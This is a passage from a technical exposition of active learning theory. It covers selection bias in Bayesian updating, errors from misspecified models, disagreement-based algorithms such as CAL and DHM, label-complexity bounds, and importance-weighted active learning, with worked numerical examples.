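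$$p(\theta \mid D_n) = \frac{p(\theta)\prod_t p(y_t \mid x_t,\theta)}{\int p(\theta')\prod_t p(y_t \mid x_t,\theta')\,d\theta'}.$$

The posterior is the same as if someone had fixed the queries in advance. A learner that asks only about borderline cases can therefore update on the answers in the usual way.

The cancellation fails if the selection depends on something that the learner doesn't record and that is related to the answer. Suppose half of all patients have a disease, and a clinic forwards every positive case but only half of the negative ones. Two thirds of the forwarded cases are then positive, and a learner that treats them as ordinary queries will become increasingly certain that the disease rate is 67%. The same problem arises if the learner discards some answers based on their values. The derivation also assumes that the unlabelled items carry no information about $\theta$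 and that asking one question doesn't change the answers to later ones, which may not hold when the answers are people's moral judgments.

Even when the selection probabilities cancel, the learner may not end up with a good rule. The algebra works for any model, including a wrong one, and a posterior can be the correct consequence of a wrong model. As the number of labels grows, the posterior generally concentrates on the hypothesis that maximises

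$$\int \bar q(x)\,\mathbb{E}_{y \mid x}\big[\log p(y \mid x,\theta)\big]\,dx,$$

where $\bar q(x)$ is the long-run share of queries at $x$. So the selection probabilities vanish from the formula for the posterior, but the selection still determines which items the hypothesis has to fit.

If the model is *well specified*, meaning that some hypothesis in the class describes the answers correctly, that hypothesis gives the highest expected log-probability at every $x$. It therefore has the highest expected score under any mix of queries that distinguishes it from the other hypotheses. If the model is misspecified, different hypotheses may fit best in different regions, so the mix of queries determines which one scores best overall. MacKay's concern about the correctness of the hypothesis class therefore applies here too.

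The posterior also has to be accurate. Suppose the class in the four-group example includes rules with three cuts as well as rules with one. A rule with cuts at 25, 40 and 50 classifies every item correctly, so the model is now well specified. A learner that keeps only the simplest rule consistent with its labels would still put one cut in the centre group and never query the overlooked group. A learner with an exact posterior would keep some probability on rules that make the overlooked group positive, so it would remain uncertain about that group and eventually have a reason to query it.

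The harm from an inaccurate posterior depends on how the learner uses it. If the learner uses it only to choose queries, the cancellation still holds, because $q$ can be any function of past data. Bad choices then waste labels and may leave the learner uncertain about part of the population, but exact inference from the answers would include that uncertainty in its result. If the learner also draws its conclusions from the inaccurate posterior, it can be certain about things it has never queried.

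### Fitting a line to a curve

Fitting a straight line to a curve shows how misspecification causes a permanent error. Suppose the true relationship is $y = x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, each label has a little noise, and the population is spread evenly over the interval. The learner can fit only straight lines.

The learner queries wherever its prediction is most uncertain. After $k$ labels at each end, with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the fitted line at $x$ is a weighted average of the mean label at 0 and the mean label at 1. The variance of this prediction is

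$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\big[(1-x)^2 + x^2\big],$$

which is $\sigma^2/k$ at the ends and half that in the middle. The learner therefore keeps returning to the ends. Mutual information gives the same choice, because the noise is equal everywhere.

The average label is 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 1$, so the learner approaches the line $y = x$. Its mean squared error over the population, leaving out the noise, is

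$$\int_0^1 (x - x^2)^2\,dx = \frac{1}{30}.$$

Suppose a learner fits a straight line to $y = x^2$ on $[0, 1]$ and queries only the two ends. Without noise, it learns $y = x$, whose mean squared error over the interval is six times that of the best straight line, $y = x - \tfrac{1}{6}$, which has an error of $\tfrac{1}{180}$. More labels at the ends reduce the effect of noise but don't correct this error. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 and 1,000 labels split evenly between the ends, the learner would predict about 0.5 at the midpoint, where the true value is 0.25, with a standard error of only about 0.003.

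If a learner assumes a straight line when the true relationship is curved, the labels it receives may not lead it to change its queries. Sloman and colleagues point out that in Bayesian linear regression with a fixed noise level, the choice of queries doesn't depend on the labels, so the learner could list all its queries before receiving any. A few labels near the middle of the input range would reveal the curve, but a learner that assumes a straight line scores them as less informative than labels at the ends.

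The same queries would do no harm if the model class contained the true curve. Sloman and colleagues compare the families $y = \beta x$ and $y = \beta x^2$, each fitted to data from only part of the range of $x$. The true curve belongs to the second family, so an estimate of $\beta$ from one part of the range gives the right predictions everywhere else. In the first family no value of $\beta$ is correct, and predictions get much worse outside the part used for fitting.

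Adding some random queries to the line-fitter helps less than one might expect. The curve can be written as

$$x^2 = \big(x - \tfrac14\big) + \big(x - \tfrac12\big)^2,$$

which is a straight line plus a bowl centred on the middle of the interval. If the queries are symmetric about the middle, the best a line can do is replace the bowl with its average height over the queries, which is their variance $V$. The learner therefore fits $y = x - \tfrac14 + V$, and its error is $\tfrac{1}{180} + (V - \tfrac{1}{12})^2$.

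| Queries | Variance $V$ | Fitted line | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the ends | 0.250 | $x$ | 0.0333 |
| 90% at the ends, 10% random | 0.233 | $x - 0.017$ | 0.0281 |
| All random | 0.083 | $x - 0.167$ | 0.0056 |

If 10% of its queries are random, the learner gets enough labels across the interval to detect that a line is the wrong shape. But if it keeps fitting a line and weights every label equally, its error stays about five times the minimum. The random labels are too few to offset the effect of the others on the fit, so some corrections reweight the labels.

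*A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (Machnio, Nielsen and Ghazi, 2026) bounds the true risk partly in terms of the loss on the labelled data and the difference between the queried items and the population. It assumes that every region with some share of the population eventually has a positive chance of being queried. This rules out the permanently overlooked group, but the line-fitter with 10% random queries satisfies the assumption and still learns the wrong line. Part of the bound shrinks automatically as labels accumulate, but the term for the difference between the queried items and the population does not.

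Querying the ends can help even when the model class is wrong, because it estimates a line with less random error than scattered labels do. This matters when labels are few and noisy. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a least-squares line has lower expected error with queries at the ends than with random queries, up to about 28 labels. With more labels, random queries do better because the bias from querying the ends outweighs the reduction in random error.

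### Where the extra error comes from

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split the error of a misspecified learner into three parts. Write $f^\star$ for the truth, $\bar f$ for the best rule in the class and $\hat f$ for the rule the learner ends up with. Averaging over the population, the squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f^\star)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - \bar f)^2\big] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f^\star)(\hat f - \bar f)\big].$$

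The first term is the error of the best rule, which no choice of data can reduce. The second is the distance between the learned rule and the best one. The last is positive when the difference between the two rules makes the best rule's mistakes worse, and negative when it offsets them. Tang and colleagues call these cases *error amplification* and *de-amplification*.

In the line example, the terms are $\tfrac{1}{180}$, $\tfrac{1}{36}$ and zero, which add up to $\tfrac{1}{30}$. The last term is always zero when the learned and best rules are both lines and the best one minimises squared error over the population. In the four-group example, the last term is −5%. With negative labels as 0 and positive labels as 1, squared error equals the error rate. The best cut has an error of 2.5%, and the learned cut disagrees with it on 7.5% of the population. These add up to 10%, but the learned cut's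 true error is 5%, because it corrects the best cut's mistakes in the left half of the centre group.

Tang and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the error, proportional to the largest ratio of any item's frequency in the population to its frequency among the queries. For a learner that queries only the two ends, this ratio is infinite, so the bound places no limit on the error. They propose an acquisition function that rewards representative and de-amplifying queries as well as informative ones. In their experiments, it did better than standard information gain when the model was misspecified.

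Sloman and colleagues measured the extra error in simulations. They generated noisy data from quadratic curves and had a learner fit a line, a quadratic or a cubic using 100 queries, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. When the learner fit a quadratic or a cubic, queries chosen for information gain lowered the risk faster than random queries, though both ended at about the same level. When the learner fit a line, the chosen queries led to a higher risk than random ones.

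The learner's choices didn't depend on the answers, so it made the same skewed set of queries on every curve, but those queries added more risk when even the best line fitted badly. In other kinds of model, the answers do affect later queries, so misspecification can distort the selection as well as the fit.

Sloman and colleagues found that the extra risk disappeared when the learner assumed ten times the actual noise. The result was almost the same when they kept this assumption but gave the learner the original queries, so the benefit came from the model predicting a wider range of outcomes, not from better queries. Because they measured risk by log loss, the added uncertainty could lower the risk without making the point predictions more accurate. In the example of $y = x^2$, a least-squares learner that assumes more noise still fits $y = x$, with the same squared error of $\tfrac{1}{30}$.

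The problem also arises with models other than lines. In another set of simulations by Sloman and colleagues, the learner chose from 200 gambles, each with one possible gain and one possible loss, and asked a simulated person whether they would accept the gamble. The learner assumed that people follow expected utility theory, in which a person weights the value of each outcome by its probability. When the simulated people did so, chosen questions led to good predictions faster than random ones. Sloman and colleagues then simulated people who follow cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better because it accounts for how people treat gains and losses differently and distort probabilities. They set its parameters so that no version of expected utility theory could match the choices. The learner that chose its questions then predicted the answers to the full set of gambles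 worse than the one that asked at random.

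## How many labels choosing can save

In the four-group example, the learner went wrong because it relied on a single fitted rule for items it had never queried. A more cautious learner queries every item whose label it can't yet infer. Dasgupta calls such learners *mellow* and those that look for the most informative query *aggressive*. A learner's *label complexity* is the number of labels it needs to reach a given error with high probability. Even mellow learners often have exponentially lower label complexity than passive ones.

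### Querying only where hypotheses disagree

The theory begins with the *separable* case, in which some hypothesis in the class classifies every item correctly. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner proposed the simplest mellow learner in 1994, and researchers call it CAL after them. It works on a stream:

1. Take the next unlabelled item.
2. Check whether any two hypotheses in the version space disagree about its label.
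3. If they do, query the item and drop every hypothesis that contradicts the answer.
4. If they all agree, record the label they agree on without a query.

In step 4, a unanimous label must be correct because the true hypothesis never leaves the version space. After $n$ items, CAL has all $n$ labels and can be exactly as accurate as a passive learner that requested every one, though in the worst case CAL requests them all too.

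The version space may contain infinitely many hypotheses, but the learner doesn't have to list them. It can add the new item to its training data as a positive and run an ordinary training program to find a hypothesis that fits all the data, then do the same with the item as a negative. If both attempts succeed, the version space contains hypotheses that label the item differently. If only one succeeds, the label used in that attempt is correct.

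For a cut on a line, CAL queries an item only if it falls between the rightmost known negative and the leftmost known positive. It takes such items as they arrive and makes no effort to find the middle one. An item to the left of the cut qualifies only if it is closer to the cut than every earlier item on that side, and the $k$-th item on that side has a $1/k$ chance of this. If a million items arrive, half on each side, the expected number of queries is

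$$2\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \cdots + \tfrac{1}{500{,}000}\right) \approx 27.$$

Binary search needs 20, so choosing the best query each time saves only seven more labels.

### The disagreement coefficient

Two quantities determine CAL's label complexity for other hypothesis classes. One is the VC dimension $d$, which also appears in the query-by-committee theorem. It is the largest number of items that the class can label in every possible way. Cuts have a VC dimension of 1. Intervals, which are positive between two endpoints and negative elsewhere, have a VC dimension of 2. An interval can give two items any combination of labels, but it can't make the outer two of three items positive and the middle one negative. In the separable case, a passive learner needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ labels for an error of $\varepsilon$.

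The other quantity measures how widely the remaining hypotheses disagree. Define the distance between two hypotheses as the share of the population on which they give different labels. Let $h^*$ be the best hypothesis in the class, and let $B(h^*, r)$ contain every hypothesis within distance $r$ of it. For a set $V$ of hypotheses, the *disagreement region* $\mathrm{DIS}(V)$ contains every item on which at least two of them differ. Hanneke's *disagreement coefficient* is

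$$\theta = \sup_{r>0} \frac{P\big[\mathrm{DIS}(B(h^*, r))\big]}{r}.$$

For cuts on a line, a cut is within distance $r$ of the true cut if at most a share $r$ of the population lies between them. Such cuts can fall on either side of the true cut, so the disagreement region holds a share $r$ of the population on each side, or $2r in total. Therefore $\theta = 2r/r = 2$.

A rough argument shows how $\theta$ and $d$ determine the number of labels. Suppose every hypothesis in the version space has an error of at most $r$. To halve that maximum, the learner needs the labels of about $d/r$ more random items, just as a passive learner would. But an item falls in the disagreement region with probability at most $\theta r$, so the learner queries only about $\theta r \times d/r = \theta d$ of them and infers the rest. Reducing the error to $\varepsilon$ takes $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ halvings, for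 a total of about

$$\theta\, d \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$$

labels. The exact theorem includes further factors that are logarithmic in $d$, $\theta$ and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

With $d = 10$, $\theta = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the formula gives about 130 labels, compared with 1,000 for passive learning. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.0001 raises these numbers to about 270 and 100,000. These figures leave out constants and the extra logarithmic factors, so they show how the two label counts grow but don't predict how many labels a real task would need.

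The coefficient depends on the population as well as the class. For straight boundaries through the origin, with items spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions, it is at most $\sqrt d$. In ten dimensions that is about 3.2, which raises the estimate from 130 labels to 210. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) derives an upper bound for decision trees. Some definitions, including the one in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026), include only distances above $\varepsilon$. The coefficient then can't exceed $1/\varepsilon$, but at that value the bound guarantees no saving.

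### Small targets

In the class of intervals, some targets still need about $1/\varepsilon$ labels. Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, explain this with a row of positions, exactly one of which is positive. If there are 100 equally common positions, a rule that labels them all negative has an error of 1%, so the learner has to find the positive one to do better.

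A negative answer eliminates only one position in 100. If all positions are equally likely to be the positive one, the first label carries 0.08 bits, compared with one bit in binary search. The learner can't choose a better query, because every query tests a single position. It needs about 50 queries on average and 99 in the worst case. The number of queries grows in proportion to the number of positions $n$, which is $1/\varepsilon$. Wang and Dughmi note that inventing queries doesn't help either.

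Wide intervals are much easier to learn. If an interval holds 20% of the population, a learner that labels random points finds one inside it after five attempts on average, and two binary searches then find its ends. The disagreement coefficient reflects both stages. Suppose the target holds a share $w$ of the population. The hypotheses within a distance $r$ just above $w$ include tiny intervals anywhere on the line, so they disagree about everything, and the ratio of the disagreement region to $r$ is about $1/w$. For $r$ below $w$, every remaining interval overlaps the target, and the disagreement region holds at most $4r$, so the ratio is at most 4. The coefficient is therefore 5 for a target that holds 20% of the population and 100 for one that holds 1%.

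In *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014), Hanneke and Yang identify which classes contain such hard cases. Their *star number* is the largest number of items for which the class has some hypothesis $h_0$ and, for each item, another hypothesis that differs from $h_0$ on that item and none of the others. It is 2 for cuts, because only the nearest item on each side of a cut can change its label alone. It is infinite for intervals, because $h_0$ can miss all the items and a tiny interval can contain any one of them. In the separable case, a learner with a pool needs only on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ labels on every population if the star number is finite, but some populations and targets require about $1/\varepsilon$ if it is infinite.

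The star number also explains why choosing queries doesn't help with straight boundaries in a plane unless we assume something about the population. If the items lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, so the star number is infinite. Unlike with intervals, a learner that can invent items needs only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ labels here, because it can ask about points between and beyond the items in the pool.

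These worst cases let the target shrink as $\varepsilon$ does. Active learning helps more if the target stays fixed. *Activized Learning* (2012) proves that, without noise and with a finite VC dimension, any passive algorithm can be turned into an active one that eventually needs fewer labels, for every nontrivial target and population. For example, finding an interval that holds a thousandth of the population takes about 1,000 labels, but after that, each halving of the error takes only a few more. A learner with a budget of 500 labels would probably never benefit.

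### Keeping every near-best hypothesis

CAL fails if no hypothesis is perfect. In the four-group example, a positive label from the overlooked group and a negative label from the left half of the centre group together rule out every cut, leaving the version space empty. A single wrong label can also eliminate the best hypothesis permanently.

In the *agnostic* case, we don't assume that a perfect hypothesis exists. Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford made the first real progress on this case in 2006 with the A² algorithm, which needs fewer labels than passive learning for cuts and for some straight boundaries. In 2007, Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni introduced DHM, an algorithm that *Activized Learning* credits with setting a new standard of simplicity.

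DHM queries an item when the surviving hypotheses disagree about it, as CAL does, but a hypothesis can survive some mistakes. The version below is a simplified one from Dasgupta's survey. After $t$ items, every item has a label, which the learner either queried or inferred. Let $\mathrm{err}_t(h)$ be the share of these labels that $h$ gets wrong, and let $h_t$ be the hypothesis with the lowest share. The survivors are

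$$H_{t+1} = \{h \in H_t : \mathrm{err}_t(h) \le \mathrm{err}_t(h_t) + \Delta_t\}.$$

The margin $\Delta_t$ allows for sampling error and shrinks as items accumulate. It must be large enough that the best hypothesis $h^*$ almost certainly survives every round.

When all the surviving hypotheses agree on an item, the inferred label is the one $h^*$ would give, but the oracle might have given a different one. For example, suppose the learner has seen 1,000 items, queried 200 and inferred the labels of the other 800. If the oracle had labeled those 800 too, it might have contradicted 80 of the inferred labels.

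| | Mistakes on the 200 queried items | Error with inferred labels | Error with the oracle's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 30 | 3.0% | 11.0% |
| Hypothesis B | 44 | 4.4% | 12.4% |

Both hypotheses agree with all 800 inferred labels, so the learner counts no mistakes on those examples. With the oracle's labels, each hypothesis would have 80 more mistakes. The inferred labels therefore lower both measured error rates by 8 percentage points, but A's is 1.4 points lower than B's either way. The learner underestimates the risk of every surviving hypothesis by the same amount, so it still ranks them correctly.

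Because every item gets a label, the training data also keep the population's mix of items. In the four-group example, the centre group makes up about 5% of DHM's training data however often the learner queries it. At first, cuts on both sides of the overlooked group are still possible, so the learner queries that group too.

### The cost of noise

Let $\nu$ be the lowest error of any hypothesis in the class. The learner's goal is now an error of at most $\nu + \varepsilon$. Leaving out smaller logarithmic factors, DHM needs at most on the order of

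$$\theta\left(d\log^2\frac1\varepsilon + \frac{d\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

labels, while passive learning needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon + d\nu/\varepsilon^2$. If $\nu$ is small compared with $\varepsilon$, the first term in DHM's bound dominates and the saving is again exponential. Otherwise the second term takes over.

No algorithm can avoid that second term in general. For any class with a finite VC dimension $d$, there is a population on which every active learner needs at least on the order of $d\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels. The corresponding lower bound for passive learning is $d\nu/\varepsilon^2$. With $d = 10$, $\nu = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these bounds are 1,000 and 10,000 labels. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.001 makes both a hundred times larger, so the saving from active learning stays at a factor of ten.

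An example shows where both numbers come from. Suppose 80% of the population is easy to label, and the other 20% consists of ten equally common ambiguous items. Each ambiguous item gets its more likely label 55% of the time. Even the best rule is wrong on 45% of these cases, so $\nu$ is 0.09. Choosing the less likely label for five of the ten items adds 0.01 to the error.

After 100 labels for one ambiguous item, the observed share of positives has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, as large as the lean the learner is trying to detect. An active learner therefore needs at least about 100 labels for each ambiguous item, or 1,000 in total. A passive learner needs about 5,000, because only one in five of its randomly chosen labels is for an ambiguous item. The active learner saves labels by skipping the easy items, but its labels for the ambiguous items are just as noisy.

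Evenly spread noise does much less harm. Suppose the oracle gives a wrong answer 10% of the time everywhere on the line, so $\nu$ is again about 0.1. The learner can run a binary search on a million sorted items, taking a majority vote of the labels of 15 neighbouring items at each step. Each vote goes wrong about three times in 100,000, so at most 300 labels locate the cut to within about 15 places, with a failure rate below one in a thousand. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, which describes only the worst population for a class. Dasgupta finds that noise concentrated near the boundary is harder for DHM than evenly spread noise, because it makes the disagreement region noisier as the region shrinks.

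Researchers often assume something between these extremes. *Tsybakov noise* allows some labels to be arbitrarily close to a coin flip but limits how common they are, and it also assumes that the class contains the best possible rule. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) prove in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* that passive learning then needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^{2-\alpha}$ labels, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when near-even labels are rarer. With $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the formula gives 10,000 labels when $\alpha$ is 0.5, 100,000 as $\alpha$ approaches 0, and 1,000 as it approaches 1. The number of labels that active learning has to beat therefore depends heavily on the noise.

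### A saving for every hypothesis class

DHM's upper bound multiplies the noise term by $\theta$, while the lower bound doesn't. The upper bound therefore shows a saving over passive learning only if $\theta$ is less than about $1/\nu$. With $\nu = 0.1$, $d = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\theta = 100$, the upper bound is 100,000 labels, ten times the passive figure. DHM wouldn't request that many, since it never queries more items than it sees, but the bound doesn't show that it saves any labels.

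For almost two decades, nobody knew whether some hypothesis classes gain nothing from active learning when the labels are noisy. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (Hanneke, 2025) settled the question by removing $\theta$ and similar factors from the leading term of the label complexity, the part that dominates when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. For every hypothesis class, the leading term is now on the order of $d\nu^2/\varepsilon^2$, which matches the lower bound and is smaller than the passive term by a factor proportional to $\nu$.

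A factor of $\nu$ is plausible because two hypotheses with errors close to $\nu$ can disagree on at most about $2\nu$ of the population. With two classes, exactly one of them is wrong on each item where they disagree. Only labels from those items help the learner decide which hypothesis is better, so if $\nu$ is 0.1, at least about 80% of random labels don't help with this comparison.

Each pair of hypotheses in a class may disagree on only 20% of the population, but different pairs disagree in different places, so together they can disagree about every item. DHM queries an item if any pair of surviving hypotheses disagrees about it, which is why its bound depends on $\theta$.

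Hanneke's algorithm gradually prunes the hypothesis class while it separates out the regions where labels have high variance. Hanneke and colleagues use a similar strategy in their 2026 algorithm for passive learning, which shows how such a separation can work:

1. Look for two surviving hypotheses that have nearly the same error in the current region but disagree on a large part of it.
2. Move the items on which they disagree into a noisy region, and repeat until no such pair remains outside it.
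3. Outside the noisy region, look for hypotheses with low error on the items there.
4. Drop hypotheses whose error is too high, then repeat the process inside the noisy region with a stricter standard for what counts as noisy.

Suppose two hypotheses disagree on 10% of the population, and their errors differ by only 0.2 percentage points. Where they disagree, one is right on 5.1% of the population and the other on 4.9%, so the labels hardly favour either. Once the learner has moved all such items into the noisy region, a hypothesis that differs much from the best one on the remaining items also has a clearly higher error there, so a few labels are enough to reject it. The learner can then spend most of its labels on the noisy region. In the example with ten ambiguous items, that region held 20% of the population, and the whole saving came from avoiding the other 80%.

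The total number of labels includes more than the leading term. If $\nu$ is zero, the leading term vanishes, but finding a tiny interval still takes about $1/\varepsilon$ labels. Any bound that holds for all classes must therefore include another term at least that large for classes like intervals. Intervals have $d = 2$, so with $\nu = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the leading term is about 2 labels and the other is at least about 100. With $\nu = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the leading term is about 20,000 labels and the search for a small interval adds on the order of 1,000. The "always better" claim therefore concerns demanding accuracy targets on noisy problems, and we can infer little from it about small labelling budgets.

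Hanneke's theorem also covers only the number of labels, not computing time. Pruning a large class while checking for disagreement between its members is hard with the models people use. Zhu and Nowak raise this objection to an earlier disagreement-based algorithm, which has to maintain a version space and test whether each item lies in the disagreement region. They see no general way to implement either step. The same difficulty makes Hanneke's algorithm more useful as a proof of what is possible than as a method for training a neural network.

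### From guarantees to working learners

DHM is simpler, but its margin $\Delta_t$ causes trouble in practice. Suppose the class has 1,000 hypotheses and the learner wants to be 95% sure of keeping the best one, $h^*$. After 1,000 items, the simplest standard bound puts each measured error within 7.3 percentage points of the true one. The measured error of $h^*$ could be that much too high and a rival's that much too low, so the learner has to keep every hypothesis within about 15 points of the lowest measured error. Many poor hypotheses survive and disagree about many items, so the learner queries far more than it needs to. Replacing the margin with a smaller number chosen by trial and error reduces the queries, but the learner may then drop $h^*$, and the guarantee no longer holds.

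Dasgupta tested how well DHM would do with a perfect margin, just large enough to keep $h^*$. A real learner can't calculate this margin because it doesn't know which hypothesis is $h^*$. The items came from two overlapping clouds in ten dimensions, and the best straight boundary had an error of 5%. DHM queried fewer than 70 of 500 items, and after 50 queries it was as accurate as a passive learner with about 500 labels. But it did no better than the passive learner until its error fell to about 8%. Early on, a mellow learner queries nearly every item because the hypotheses disagree about almost all of them.

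Clusters in the data can produce savings earlier. Dasgupta describes an algorithm, called DH after him and Hsu, that first arranges the pool into a tree of nested clusters without using labels. The learner then chooses a cluster and queries a random item from it. If the labels in a cluster are mixed, the learner moves down the tree to smaller clusters; if they are nearly all the same, it moves on to other clusters. At the end, the learner gives every item the majority label of its cluster. Because the queried items in each cluster are a random sample, the learner always has a valid estimate of how many mistakes this labeling makes, and it can't assign high confidence to a cluster it has never sampled.

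DH depends on how well the clusters match the classes. For 10,000 handwritten digits, a standard clustering method produced a tree in which giving each of 50 clusters its majority label would misclassify 12% of the images. If a tree contains $k$ clusters that are each pure except for a share $\varepsilon$ of their points, and the deepest of them is $m$ levels down, on the order of $km/\varepsilon$ labels are enough for an error of about $\varepsilon$. This bound doesn't depend on a hypothesis class, but it grows like $1/\varepsilon$, so it doesn't guarantee the exponential saving of CAL.

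Mellow learners can also use far more queries than necessary. Suppose 128 positions contain one positive, and the pool also includes seven very rare items whose labels give its position in binary. Querying those seven items reveals the answer, but CAL takes items as they arrive and would typically query dozens of positions first. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (Price and Zhou, 2023) describes an algorithm for the agnostic case that avoids such a large excess. If any algorithm can reach an error of order $\eta$ with $m^*$ queries, this one does so with on the order of $m^* \log |H|$, where $|H|$ is the number of hypotheses. The paper also proves that reducing the extra factor of $\log |H|$ is NP-hard in general.

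None of these guarantees covers uncertainty sampling, or BALD and EPIG with an approximate posterior. Those methods choose queries using one fitted model or a few sampled ones, and they usually train only on the queried items. The four-group example proves that uncertainty sampling can settle on the wrong rule, so no theorem can show that it works on every problem. The evidence for using it with neural networks comes from experiments, in which it has saved many labels on some tasks and none on others.

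Running DHM on a neural network wouldn't restore the guarantee, because its proof requires a training program that finds the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes on the data. Finding that hypothesis is NP-hard even for linear boundaries in many dimensions, so in practice programs minimise a smoother loss instead. The guaranteed label counts would be of little use anyway. For a class with a VC dimension of one million, even CAL's formula with $\theta = 2$ gives about 13 million labels for an error of 1%.

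The guarantees also measure success against the best hypothesis in the class, whose error $\nu$ may be high. This matters if someone later uses the data to train a better model. In the earlier example, the 80 labels that DHM inferred wrongly do no harm when the learner compares A with B. But a richer class might contain a rule that gets those 80 items right, and under DHM's labels that rule would appear to get all 80 wrong. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) offers an alternative that keeps no version space and weights each queried item, so that its data provide unbiased risk estimates even for hypotheses outside the learner's class.

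## Correcting the bias with weights

A learner can correct for its own selection if it picks queries at random and records the probability of picking each one. For example, if it queries items of some kind with probability 1/10, each one it queries stands for ten in the population, so the learner multiplies the loss on that item by ten. In general, an item queried with probability $p$ gets the weight $1/p$. Statisticians call this *inverse-probability weighting*, and machine-learning researchers usually call it *importance weighting*.

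Weighting corrects the ranking in the four-group example. Suppose 1,000 items arrive, and the learner queries every item in the centre group and a random tenth of the rest. On average it gets 50 labels with weight 1 from the centre group and 95 labels with weight 10 from the other three groups. The cut at 25 misclassifies 25 of the labelled centre items, for a weighted error of 25. The cut at 50 misclassifies about five labelled items from the overlooked group, for a weighted error of about 50, so the cut at 25 ranks first.

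| Rule | True error | Unweighted error on 145 labels | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut at 25 | 2.5% | 17% | 2.5% |
| Cut at 50 | 5% | 3.4% | 5% |

The weighted figures are right on average, but any one sample can be misleading. About 11% of the time, the learner gets two or fewer labels from the overlooked group, and the cut at 50 still looks better. The estimates become much less reliable if the learner queries each member of that group with a probability of 1% instead of 10%. There is then a 61% chance that it gets no labels from the group, while a single label would add 10 percentage points to the estimated error of the cut at 50.

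### Importance-weighted active learning

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, built a learner for streams around these weights. Researchers call it IWAL.

1. Take the next unlabelled item $x_t$.
2. Choose a query probability $p_t$, using the item and everything the learner has seen so far.
3. Toss a coin that lands heads with probability $p_t$. On heads, query the label and store the item with weight $1/p_t$. On tails, discard the item.
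4. Fit the hypothesis with the lowest weighted loss on the stored items.

Let $Q_t$ be 1 if the learner queried item $t$ and 0 if it didn't. After $T$ items, the estimated risk of a hypothesis $h$ is

$$L_T(h) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{Q_t}{p_t}\,\ell\big(h(x_t), y_t\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss. The ratio $Q_t/p_t$ equals $1/p_t$ with probability $p_t$ and is otherwise zero, so it averages 1, and each term averages the loss on a random item. This works for any positive query probabilities, provided the coin toss doesn't depend on the hidden label.

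Small probabilities make the estimate noisy. For an item with a loss of 1, the variance of its term is $1/p_t - 1$, which is 1 at a probability of 0.5, 9 at 0.1 and 99 at 0.01. A floor $p_{\min}$ on the query probability therefore limits how much any one label can move the estimate. With such a floor and a finite hypothesis class $H$, Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every hypothesis in the class has an estimated risk within

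$$\frac{\sqrt 2}{p_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(2/\delta)}{T}}$$

of its true risk. For 1,000 hypotheses, a million items and 95% confidence, this is 4.6 percentage points with a floor of 0.1 and 46 points with a floor of 0.01.

The bound shrinks to zero as items accumulate, so the learner approaches the best hypothesis in its class on any population. Uncertainty sampling has no such guarantee, as the four-group example shows. The theorem doesn't show that the learner saves labels, though. With a floor of 0.1, it guarantees only that the learner needs at most about 200 times as many labels as a passive one. That figure is pessimistic because it comes from the largest possible weight. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* uses the variance instead, and the main term of its bound grows like $1/\sqrt{p_{\min}}$, so lowering the floor from 0.1 to 0.01 makes that term about three times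 larger instead of ten.

A fixed floor also limits how many labels the learner can save. With a floor of 0.1, the learner queries at least a tenth of the items it sees, however accurate it already is.

### Setting the query probability

Beygelzimer and colleagues also found a way to do without a fixed floor. Their *loss-weighting* rule keeps a set $H_t$ of surviving hypotheses, much as DHM does, and drops those whose weighted loss is clearly too high. The query probability is the largest difference in loss that the item could produce between two survivors:

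$$p_t = \max_{f,\,g \in H_t,\; y}\; \ell\big(f(x_t), y\big) - \ell\big(g(x_t), y\big).$$

Losses are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the loss is squared error and the surviving models' predicted probabilities of a positive label range from 0.6 to 0.9. A negative label would give losses of 0.36 and 0.81, which differ by 0.45, so the learner queries with probability 0.45. If the predictions range only from 0.85 to 0.9, the query probability falls to about 0.09.

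The rule needs no floor because the learner only has to compare survivors with each other. A rarely queried item gets a large weight, but the survivors' losses on it differ by at most $p_t$, so after weighting they differ by at most 1. The learner never queries items on which all survivors have the same loss, and as with DHM's inferred labels, skipping them doesn't change how the survivors rank.

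With high probability, the best hypothesis survives throughout, and the number of items the learner has to see is within a constant factor of what a passive learner needs. The expected number of queries among the first $T$ items is at most

$$4\theta K\Big(L^* T + O\big(\sqrt{T\ln(|H|T/\delta)}\big)\Big).$$

Here $\theta$ is a version of the disagreement coefficient for general losses, and $L^*$ is the lowest risk in the class. $K$ measures how much the effect of changing a prediction depends on the true label. It is 1 for the error rate but infinite for hinge loss, the usual loss for support vector machines, so the bound is useless for that loss. With $\theta = 2$, $K = 1$ and $L^* = 0.02$, the first term allows queries on 16% of the items. The lower bound for noisy labels in the previous section implies that, in the worst case, no learner can avoid a term proportional to $L^*T$.

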